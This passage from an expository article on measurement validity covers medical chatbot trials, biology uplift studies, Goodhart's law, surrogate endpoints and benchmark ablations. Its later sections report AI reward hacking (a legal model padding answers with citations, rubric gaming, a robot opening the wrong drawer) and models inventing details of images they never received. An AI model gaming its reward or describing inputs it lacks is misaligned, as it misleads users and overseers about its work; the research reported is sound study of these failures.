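The first loss occurred because the models had to rely on what participants told them. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would ask for the missing details, because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

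The second loss was larger. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants' final answers included one at most half as often. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

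Command R+ did worst when given the full scenarios, but it mentioned a relevant condition to participants most often. The margin of error in the conversations was about six points for each model, so this reversal could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that a model's score when tested alone predicted how useful it would be in conversation.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers also tested whether two cheaper methods could have predicted these results. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions. For each combination of model and scenario, they compared the model's accuracy on the matching questions with the accuracy of the participants who used it. The model scored higher in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing an action. The two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.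 In several cases, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly while fewer than 20% of participants gave the right answer.

The second method replaced each participant with another language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. They were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

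To be useful, simulated patients should at least do worse in the scenarios that people find harder. The researchers tested this by fitting straight lines relating people's scores to simulated patients' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored ten points higher in a scenario, people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they offer little support for replacing people with simulations.

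These tests mostly compare scenarios, so they show that a high score on questions about meningitis poorly predicts how well people will handle a meningitis scenario. A developer may also want to know whether a model with a higher overall exam score would help people more, but three models are too few to tell.

The setting was also artificial. Participants received £2.25 to imagine symptoms they did not have. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or panic and leave more out. The data date from August to October 2024, and the models are now several generations old. Newer models may ask better questions and commit more clearly to one answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues consider it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users.

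### Two studies of novices in biology

Two studies from February 2026 tested whether language models help novices with *dual-use* biology, where the same knowledge could serve research or cause harm. Both compared people with access to models against people with only the internet, and their results were very different.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without access to models on eight computer-based benchmarks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, which is still a large gain.

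The novices using models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use language models, so this does not show that the novices had become experts. On most benchmarks, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using models, which suggests that the novices sometimes ignored good answers or changed them for the worse.

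The assignment was only partly random. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. The researchers randomly assigned each of another 47, who had a technical background, to one condition. On the one benchmark where the novices with models did no better, both groups had received the key research paper at the start. The models may therefore have helped mainly by finding information, although mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by models also affected that benchmark.

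In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices working in a real laboratory to use the internet with or without language models over eight weeks. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in. The main outcome was completion of a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

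The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to models raising it to more than two and a half times its level without them. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

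Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference, 68.8% against 55.3%, fell just short of statistical significance. In an analysis devised after the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

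The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Converted to an odds ratio, the laboratory trial's interval runs from about 0.2 to 3.0, which excludes the 4.16 found on the computer-based tasks but overlaps slightly with the lower end of that study's interval. More importantly, the studies measured different things. Zhang, Knight and colleagues randomised many of their participants, but their outcome was a score on benchmark questions. Their results show that models help novices answer such questions, but not whether this carries over to laboratory work. The laboratory trial tested that directly and found that any effect on completion was probably smaller than the computer-based results would suggest.

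### Comparing one model with another

As AI becomes part of ordinary work, researchers find it harder to recruit people who will work without it. METR began a second study of developers in August 2025, with 57 participants, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. It later concluded that selection effects were severe enough to require a different design. For example, if developers don't submit the tasks they most want AI for, the study will cover only tasks where AI makes less difference, and random assignment can't correct for the missing ones.

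METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means giving an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

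This design suits a company that already uses AI and is deciding whether to upgrade. It fixes the task in advance, so participants cannot choose which work enters the study. It doesn't show whether either model is better than working without AI, and a result from one task may not hold for others. A program's running time is unusually easy to measure, while in much other research people would have to judge whether the result was good.

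### Rare harms, slow effects and replaced systems

A trial large enough to detect an average benefit can easily miss a rare harm. If researchers observe no serious harm in n independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. Each group in the medical trial had 600 conversations, so even if a group had no serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 200. At that rate, a service that handled a million similar conversations would cause serious harm in about 5,000 of them.

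In the medical trial, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This shows that such dangerous errors can happen, but not how often. Estimating their frequency would require many more conversations about the same emergency, or records from actual use that include the cases where nothing went wrong.

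The longest of these studies ran for eight weeks, which is probably too short to detect the gradual loss of skills that Mondal and Bhardwaj worry about. Maintainers who accept a change are also only predicting that the code will be easy to maintain. Adding more reviewers would reduce random disagreement in these predictions, but it would not remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for familiar code.

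Studies of people are also slow compared with AI development. Bean, Payne and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024, and *Nature Medicine* published the paper in February 2026. Epoch's shorter exercise needed a new round within a month because the leading models had changed. The percentages in such studies go out of date quickly, but researchers can reuse the scenarios, scoring and control conditions. The 1,298 participants in the medical trial received £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, so repeating it with a new model would be cheap compared with an eight-week laboratory trial.

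### Did the measure or the users cause the gap?

When a system scores well on a benchmark but people do badly with it, the benchmark may have measured the wrong thing, or people may have failed to use what the system could offer. Users who ignore correct advice may need training rather than a better benchmark, but training will not help if the system lacks the knowledge they need.

The medical trial partly separates these explanations because it measured performance at three points on the same scenarios. The models could usually name a relevant condition when they had all the facts, so missing medical knowledge was not the main problem. The losses came from what participants told the models and what they took from the replies. The participants were not necessarily to blame, because a system for the public has to work with incomplete descriptions, and a benchmark that supplies every fact does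 not test whether it can.

The laboratory trial is less informative. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggest that benchmarks written by experts in technical language may overstate how useful a model is to someone who cannot recognise a wrong answer, and that their participants, who had four hours of training in using language models, may not have used them as effectively as they could. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful on the one task with enough successes to analyse. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because struggling participants may have used the models more. Randomly giving some participants much more training would be a better test.

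METR's maintainer study has the same ambiguity, because the models never saw the reviewers' comments. Giving the models those comments and having the maintainers review a second version would show how much of the 24-point gap came from allowing only one attempt.

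## Experiments that change the measure and watch the outcome

Outcome data can show that people or systems that meet a requirement also do well, but not that pushing others to meet it will help. Researchers can test whether it helps directly by deliberately changing the measure, in a randomly chosen group if possible, and seeing whether the outcome changes too.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad goal

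Some measures, like the thermometer reading in a fever, predict an outcome without affecting it. Even when a measure does affect the outcome, it can be misleading, because the treatment that changes it may also affect the outcome in other ways.

Suppose 20% of people with a high laboratory reading die within five years. A drug brings the reading down to normal, which by itself would cut the risk by 10 percentage points. But the drug also damages the heart directly, which adds 14 points:

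change in risk = effect through the measure + effect by other paths = −10 + 14 = +4

Now 24% die, although every patient's reading has improved. Researchers who recorded only the readings would consider the drug a success. If the direct damage had added 2 points instead of 14, the readings would have been the same but risk would have fallen by 8 points, so researchers cannot tell from the readings alone whether the drug raises or lowers the risk of death.

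The general warning is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong. Doctors have aimed at lower blood pressure for decades, and it still predicts strokes. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated four mechanisms that can make the law true:

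- *Regressional:* the measure is the target plus some error, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest errors.
- *Extremal:* the measure follows the target in the ordinary range but not at the unusual values that strong pressure produces.
- *Causal:* the measure and the target are correlated, but an intervention on the measure does not carry over to the target as the correlation suggests.
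- *Adversarial:* people or systems with aims of their own exploit the measure.

### The drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Survivors with these beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, and it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

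The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Enrolment began at 27 centres in June 1987, according to a trial record published by Veeva, a software company. The patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each first tried one or more of the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The researchers randomised only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, giving each either that drug or a placebo. This design favoured the theory, because the drug had already improved the measure in every patient compared. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%) had qualified for randomisation, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

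In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 56 of 730 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, a relative risk of 2.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). NEJM Journal Watch (1991) summarised the final count, which was slightly higher in both groups.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
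| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

This is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The drugs increased deaths from arrhythmia, which suppressing the beats was meant to prevent, and deaths from shock after another heart attack. The investigators could not say how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

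CAST continued with moricizine alone as CAST-II. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the new protocol sought higher-risk patients, with weaker hearts and more recent heart attacks, and allowed higher doses. In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo or no treatment. For the long-term phase, the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) gives 49 arrhythmic deaths or cardiac arrests on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence of harm therefore comes from the first two weeks, and neither phase showed any sign of benefit.

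Without a placebo group, suppression could have looked beneficial in the same patients. Those whose beats were easy to suppress had 0.59 times the risk of arrhythmic death or cardiac arrest of those whose beats were hard to suppress, and adjusting for differences such as age and heart function raised this only to 0.66. A doctor who treated everyone and compared responders with non-responders would have concluded that suppression saved lives, when responding was mostly a sign that a patient already had a better outlook. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. The extra beats indicated danger, but a drug could remove them and leave the patient in more danger than before.

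### Prentice's criteria and their weakness

In a drug trial, a measure like the count of extra beats is a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989, the year the first CAST results appeared, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition. A surrogate is valid for a treatment if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Statisticians usually turn this into four criteria:

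1. The treatment affects the surrogate.
2. The treatment affects the true outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome.

If T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, the fourth criterion is:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The invented drug above meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth, because at any given reading, treated patients have a risk 14 points higher than untreated ones. The fourth criterion therefore matters most, and it is also the hardest to establish. It requires a difference of exactly zero, and a trial that finds no significant difference may just be too small to detect one. Comparing patients at the same reading also loses the protection of randomisation. Patients who have a normal reading without the drug may have been healthier to begin with than those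 who needed the drug to reach it, so the comparison mixes the drug's effect with their earlier health.

Even a perfect result would apply only to the treatment tested, for which researchers would already have outcome data. A surrogate is meant to help them judge the next treatment before its outcomes are known.

Around 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and other statisticians developed a method that deals with this more directly. It collects many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and treats each trial as one data point:

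effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

If the points lie close to a line, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, and the line can be used to predict the benefit of a new treatment. Suppose each 10-point cut in the surrogate goes with a 2-point fall in risk, and the prediction for a new trial is uncertain by 3 points either way. A new drug would then have to cut the surrogate by more than 15 points before anyone could be confident that it lowers risk.

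Randomisation protects the estimate of the effect within each trial, but not the line fitted across trials, because the trials may differ in their patients and doses as well as in how far they moved the surrogate. A new kind of drug may also have a side effect that none of the earlier drugs had. The method is still a much better guide than a correlation among patients. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* summarises international guidance for drug trials, which calls for three kinds of support: a plausible biological link, evidence that the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials in which effects on the two correspond. The extra heartbeats had the first two kinds of support but not the third.

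### What regulators accept

Since 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has published a table of surrogate endpoints that it accepts in applications for drug approval. FDA staff members Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak report in *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (2022) that the agency uses surrogates for more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group.

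Joshua Wallach of Emory University and his colleagues examined the 37 surrogates listed for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. For each surrogate, they searched for meta-analyses, which combine many trials, relating treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on any outcome that patients would notice. According to Wonder's (2024) summary, *Associations between surrogate markers and clinical outcomes for non-oncologic chronic disease treatments*, they found none for 22 of the 37 (59%). Few of the meta-analyses for the other 15 reported a strong association.

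This falls short of the FDA's own description of its practice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* recounts that agency officials had earlier said surrogates used for traditional approval usually rested, at a minimum, on meta-analyses of this kind. A missing meta-analysis doesn't prove that a surrogate is bad. The FDA may have unpublished company data, and for rare diseases there may be too few trials to combine. But doctors and patients cannot check unpublished evidence. Joseph Ross, who also worked on the study, told RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that the agency could start by publishing a summary of the evidence for each marker.

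In 1992 the FDA introduced *accelerated approval*, which lets a drug for a serious condition reach patients on the weaker evidence of an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. In 2024 Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff published a study of 46 cancer drug uses that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, including at least nine without such a result. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still undecided.

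Some of the drugs without a proven benefit may still help. In cancer trials, patients in the control group often receive the new drug once their disease gets worse, which can hide an effect on survival. A bigger problem is that many confirmatory trials do not measure the outcome at all. Liu and other colleagues later examined 50 products for conditions other than cancer that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. RAPS reports that most of the trials behind the original approvals used surrogates, and AJMC, a managed care journal, reports that many of the confirmatory trials did too. A second trial on a surrogate can confirm that the drug changes the surrogate, but it doesn't show whether the drug improves the outcome, which the confirmatory trial was supposed to establish.

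### When a surrogate works

The argument for surrogates is that patients also die waiting for drugs that work. A trial that measures deaths may need thousands of patients and many years, while a blood test can show an effect within months.

HIV research produced both a failed surrogate and the best-known successful one. An early surrogate was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The Concorde trial gave 1,749 infected people without symptoms the drug zidovudine either immediately or only when they fell ill. Immediate treatment raised CD4 counts, but three-year survival was 92%, compared with 94% for deferred treatment.

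*Viral load*, the amount of virus in the blood, turned out to be a much better measure. Across trials of several drugs, larger falls in viral load were associated with less progression to AIDS, and the FDA came to accept it as a basis for full approval. The US death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997, as drug combinations that suppressed the virus came into use. Viral load is close to the cause of the disease, so a drug has few ways of lowering it without helping the patient. It may not reflect a drug's side effects, so trials have to record those separately.

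A measure that is biologically close to the outcome can still fail to predict it, though. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* recounts how rosiglitazone lowered blood glucose in people with diabetes. The European Union later withdrew the drug over concerns about heart disease, which a glucose reading would not reveal.

### A checklist becomes compulsory

In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported on a requirement for organisations, the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist. Surgical teams pause at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies and the number of sponges. After eight hospitals in eight cities around the world introduced the checklist, the death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients to 0.8% among 3,955, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

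Ontario then made hospitals report publicly how often they used such a checklist, and hospitals reported using it in more than 90% of operations. In a 2014 study, David Urbach and colleagues compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of the province's hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Adjusted mortality was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, an odds ratio of 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Complications barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

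Ontario's confidence interval rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the first study but still allows a reduction of up to a fifth. The lack of a significant effect therefore doesn't show that there was no effect. If the small observed fall were real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

The difference between the studies may have more than one explanation. The early study had no control hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time could account for part of its result. Its hospitals had also volunteered, and some had much more room for improvement than Ontario's, where mortality was already low.

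Another possibility is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing what the items asked. In a 2012 study, Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas whose records showed 100% compliance with the part of the checklist before the first incision. No team completed every item, and the average was 4 out of 13. If Ontario's reports were similarly inaccurate, the mandate raised the measure without changing the practice. That would be a mild form of adversarial Goodhart's law, in which busy staff met a reporting rule with the least effort.

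The surgeon Lucian Leape, commenting on the Ontario study, argued that hospitals need time and training to use a checklist properly, and three months allows little of either. A Norwegian trial gives this view some support. Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical units started using the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. Careful adoption can therefore probably reduce complications. To test whether a mandate does, a health service could randomly assign hospitals to receive either the rule alone or the rule with training, and send observers to both groups.

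### Score inflation in schools

Schools under pressure to raise test scores can teach the subject better, but they can also drop topics the test leaves out and drill the question formats it repeats. A test covers only a small sample of a subject, so scores can rise much more than knowledge does. Daniel Koretz, an education researcher at Harvard, calls this *score inflation*.

His way of detecting it is an *audit test*, a second test of the same subject on which nothing depends, so nobody has a reason to prepare for it. If pupils have learned more mathematics, both scores should rise. The estimate of inflation is the difference between the two gains:

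inflation = gain on the high-stakes test − gain on the audit test

Koretz and colleagues tried this in 1991 in a large school district that had replaced one commercial test with another. Third-graders' mathematics scores dropped by about half a school year in the first year of the new test, then climbed back to the old level over the next few years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year below earlier pupils. The schools had become good at whichever test was in use, but their pupils had not become better or worse at mathematics in general.

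A later comparison used Kentucky's state test, which carried rewards and sanctions for schools, and the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal survey with no consequences for schools. Over two years, fourth-graders' reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a very large gain, while their scores on the national test did not improve.

An audit test can mislead if it covers different material from the main test, since a school may have taught its own curriculum better. Pupils may also try less hard when nothing depends on the result. If their effort is equally low every year, their scores will be lower but the trend won't change, so Koretz compares gains rather than levels. Most of what the audits detect is adversarial in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, even when teachers break no rules and believe they are helping.

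### Training against a reward model

AI developers can put especially strong pressure on a measure, because a training run can adjust a model thousands of times to raise its score. The score often comes from a reward model, which stands in for human judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this optimization affects quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a large reward model instead and called its score the gold score. This model compared 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its replies with both the proxy and the large reward model. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell, an effect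 called *over-optimisation*.

They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which is zero if the model's replies have the same probabilities as before and grows as they change. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and beyond d = 5 the replies are worse than with no optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 replies and then checked it with up to 60,000, so it was a prediction for the larger samples rather than a curve fitted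 to them. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell.

Regressional error explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score. If the proxy is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score. But under those assumptions the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which the model starts to write replies unlike any that the proxy learned from. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they considered their 2022 models too weak to plan any.

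*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand. A model has three possible replies to a question:

| Reply | Probability | True quality | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Across the model's ordinary output, the reward score correlates with quality at 0.88. Choosing the highest-scoring of four replies raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.84, because it usually replaces B with A. Average quality then falls to 0.76 with 16 replies and 0.47 with 100, even though the average reward score keeps rising, because larger samples are more likely to include C, which the reward score overrates. C makes up only 2% of ordinary output, so this error hardly affects the correlation.

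Optimisation does not always reduce quality. If a reward model's scores are all off by the same constant, it still ranks outputs correctly, and optimising against it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and summarises a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which quality could improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. The problem can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that much the same curve fitted methods that train a language model directly on human preferences.

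More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true quality from M comparisons when the KL divergence is at most K:

greatest gain ∝ √min(log M, K), approximately

Once K exceeds log M, the gain cannot increase further without more data. While data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising M, the number of comparisons, to its fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this curve very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model). A plain logarithm fitted almost as well there (0.990), so the results are stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact formula.

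### Audit scores during training

Recent work checks for over-optimisation much as Koretz audits schools. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), two AI judges grade the model every 20 training steps. One provides the scores used to train the model, and the other is a stronger judge from a different model family. A judge that always scores too high shifts its whole curve upwards, so only a change in the model can widen the gap between the two curves.

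*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training reward rose while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on four. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. This looks like the causal mechanism, because good legal answers tend to contain citations but adding citations does not make an answer correct.

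Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two sources of the gap. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric listing what a good answer should contain, and an AI verifier decided which items the answer met. Three stronger models checked the verifier's decisions.

With a weak verifier, errors grew during training. The share of newly credited items that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% early in the medical run to 65% by the end. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With a strong verifier, the share of rejected items stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end.

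But a better verifier only made the model better at meeting the rubric. Using the rubric, the three checkers preferred the model trained with the strong verifier to the original on 85.8% of medical questions. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

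In engineers' terms, the strong verifier improved verification, but the fault was in validation. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Human judges and repeated training runs would make the result more certain, since Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting. They did not test whether rubrics with more penalties would have prevented the decline.

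### When success and failure rise together

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison that most closely resembles a drug trial. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and trained it from the same starting point with one of two rewards. Some runs used Robometer, a reward model that judges success from camera images. The control runs used the simulator's record of whether the right drawer had opened.

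| Change after training, in percentage points | Trained on Robometer | Trained on the true signal |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the right drawer | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Opened the wrong drawer instead | +10.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have been satisfied to see it rise from about 17% to 27%. Robometer also did well on the usual check of a reward model, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved very little. When a success was paired with a wrong-drawer failure, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

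Luo and colleagues' explanation is that, under gentle optimisation, a kind of behaviour becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the behaviour it can replace. Before training, the average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts together, so both successes and wrong-drawer failures could replace lower-scoring attempts. The wrong-drawer failures already made up 14% of attempts, so the robot did not have to discover a new behaviour to produce them. The mechanism is closer to regressional than extremal, except that the error is systematic rather than random.

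The rule needs only the untrained robot's attempts, so it can give a warning before training. In a second task, stacking a cube of a given colour, Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer would make the robot stack the wrong cube more often in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the rate rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell to zero.

They also changed the measure. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction had not named back in its original place in the simulation, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. Opening the wrong drawer now earned no reward, and training raised the success rate by 14.1 points but wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On a physical robot, policies trained with the original reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained with the corrected one. The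 correction requires a simulator that can put the other drawers back, but no human labels.

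## Ablation tests

An *ablation* is a test in which you remove something and check whether the result changes. People use ablations in three ways, and the same outcome means something different in each.

| What the tester removes | Example | If the result holds | If the result gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that the capability needs | Ask about an X-ray without showing it | The score does not require the capability | The score depends on the information, but perhaps not in the intended way |
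| A component of the system | Take away one of an agent's tools | The system can manage without the component, perhaps because something else does the same job | The system needs the component, or the removal broke something else |
| A requirement | Stop asking programmers to write tests | The requirement may be unnecessary for that outcome | Meeting the requirement probably helps |

### Visual questions without the images

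In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) questions about images that the models never received. The questions came from six widely used benchmarks covering academic subjects (MMMU-Pro), video (Video-MMMU and Video-MME), radiology (VQA-RAD), microscopy (MicroVQA) and general medicine (MedXpertQA-MM).

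Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks and was highest for the medical ones.

The models' answers seldom mentioned that anything was missing. A separate test in *Mirage* used 200 questions such as "What is the license plate number shown?" with no image attached. In more than 60% of their answers, on average, the models described an imaginary image without expressing any doubt. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported a Texas plate with the number BYR 3342. The same behaviour appears in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), where 28 models answered 35.5% of 1,116 scientific questions correctly with the images and 21.0% without them. Only 9.2% of their text-only answers mentioned the missing image.

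A model can often answer a question about an image from the text alone. The symptoms in the question may point to a common diagnosis, the wrong options may be implausible, or the model may have seen the question in training. To test how well a model could do with such clues, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model (3 billion parameters) on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions before this training.

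A high score on ReXVQA therefore does not require the ability to read an X-ray. This doesn't mean that the multimodal models ignored the X-rays, or that the radiologists, who had not studied 100,000 of the benchmark's questions, read them badly.

### Correcting for chance

Some of the accuracy that survives without images is luck. A fairer measure subtracts the score that guessing would earn:

corrected share = (accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

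Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly with the images and 50% without them. The plain ratio is 50 ÷ 70, or 71%. Guessing would score 25%, and subtracting that from both scores gives a corrected share of 25 ÷ 45, or 56%.

The 70–80% in *Mirage* is a plain ratio, not corrected for chance. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% correctly without images and 76.0% with them. The plain ratio is 63%, but it falls to 45% after subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both scores. Asadi and colleagues also report that the models' accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy that the images added. For GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, this is true before subtracting chance (47.9 points against 28.1) but not after (22.9 against 28.1).

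Correcting for guessing can also reveal differences between benchmarks whose uncorrected results are similar. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a small vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, on two benchmarks. Without images, the model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse. After the correction, these shares fell to 27% and 66%. The figures imply that guessing would have earned about three-quarters of the model's score with images on BLINK, but little more than half on MathVerse.

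The score expected from random guessing is not always the right baseline for a multiple-choice test, because the answer options alone can help a model choose correctly. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) removed the questions from medical tests and left only the four answer options. Three models still typically scored 40–50%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem if one answer is more common. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) included a text-only model in its tests. The model scored 91.8% on a set of questions in which the finding was always present, but answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On a larger set containing both present and absent findings, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on the two) was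 49.4%, which is no better than chance.

### Why models scored lower when told to guess

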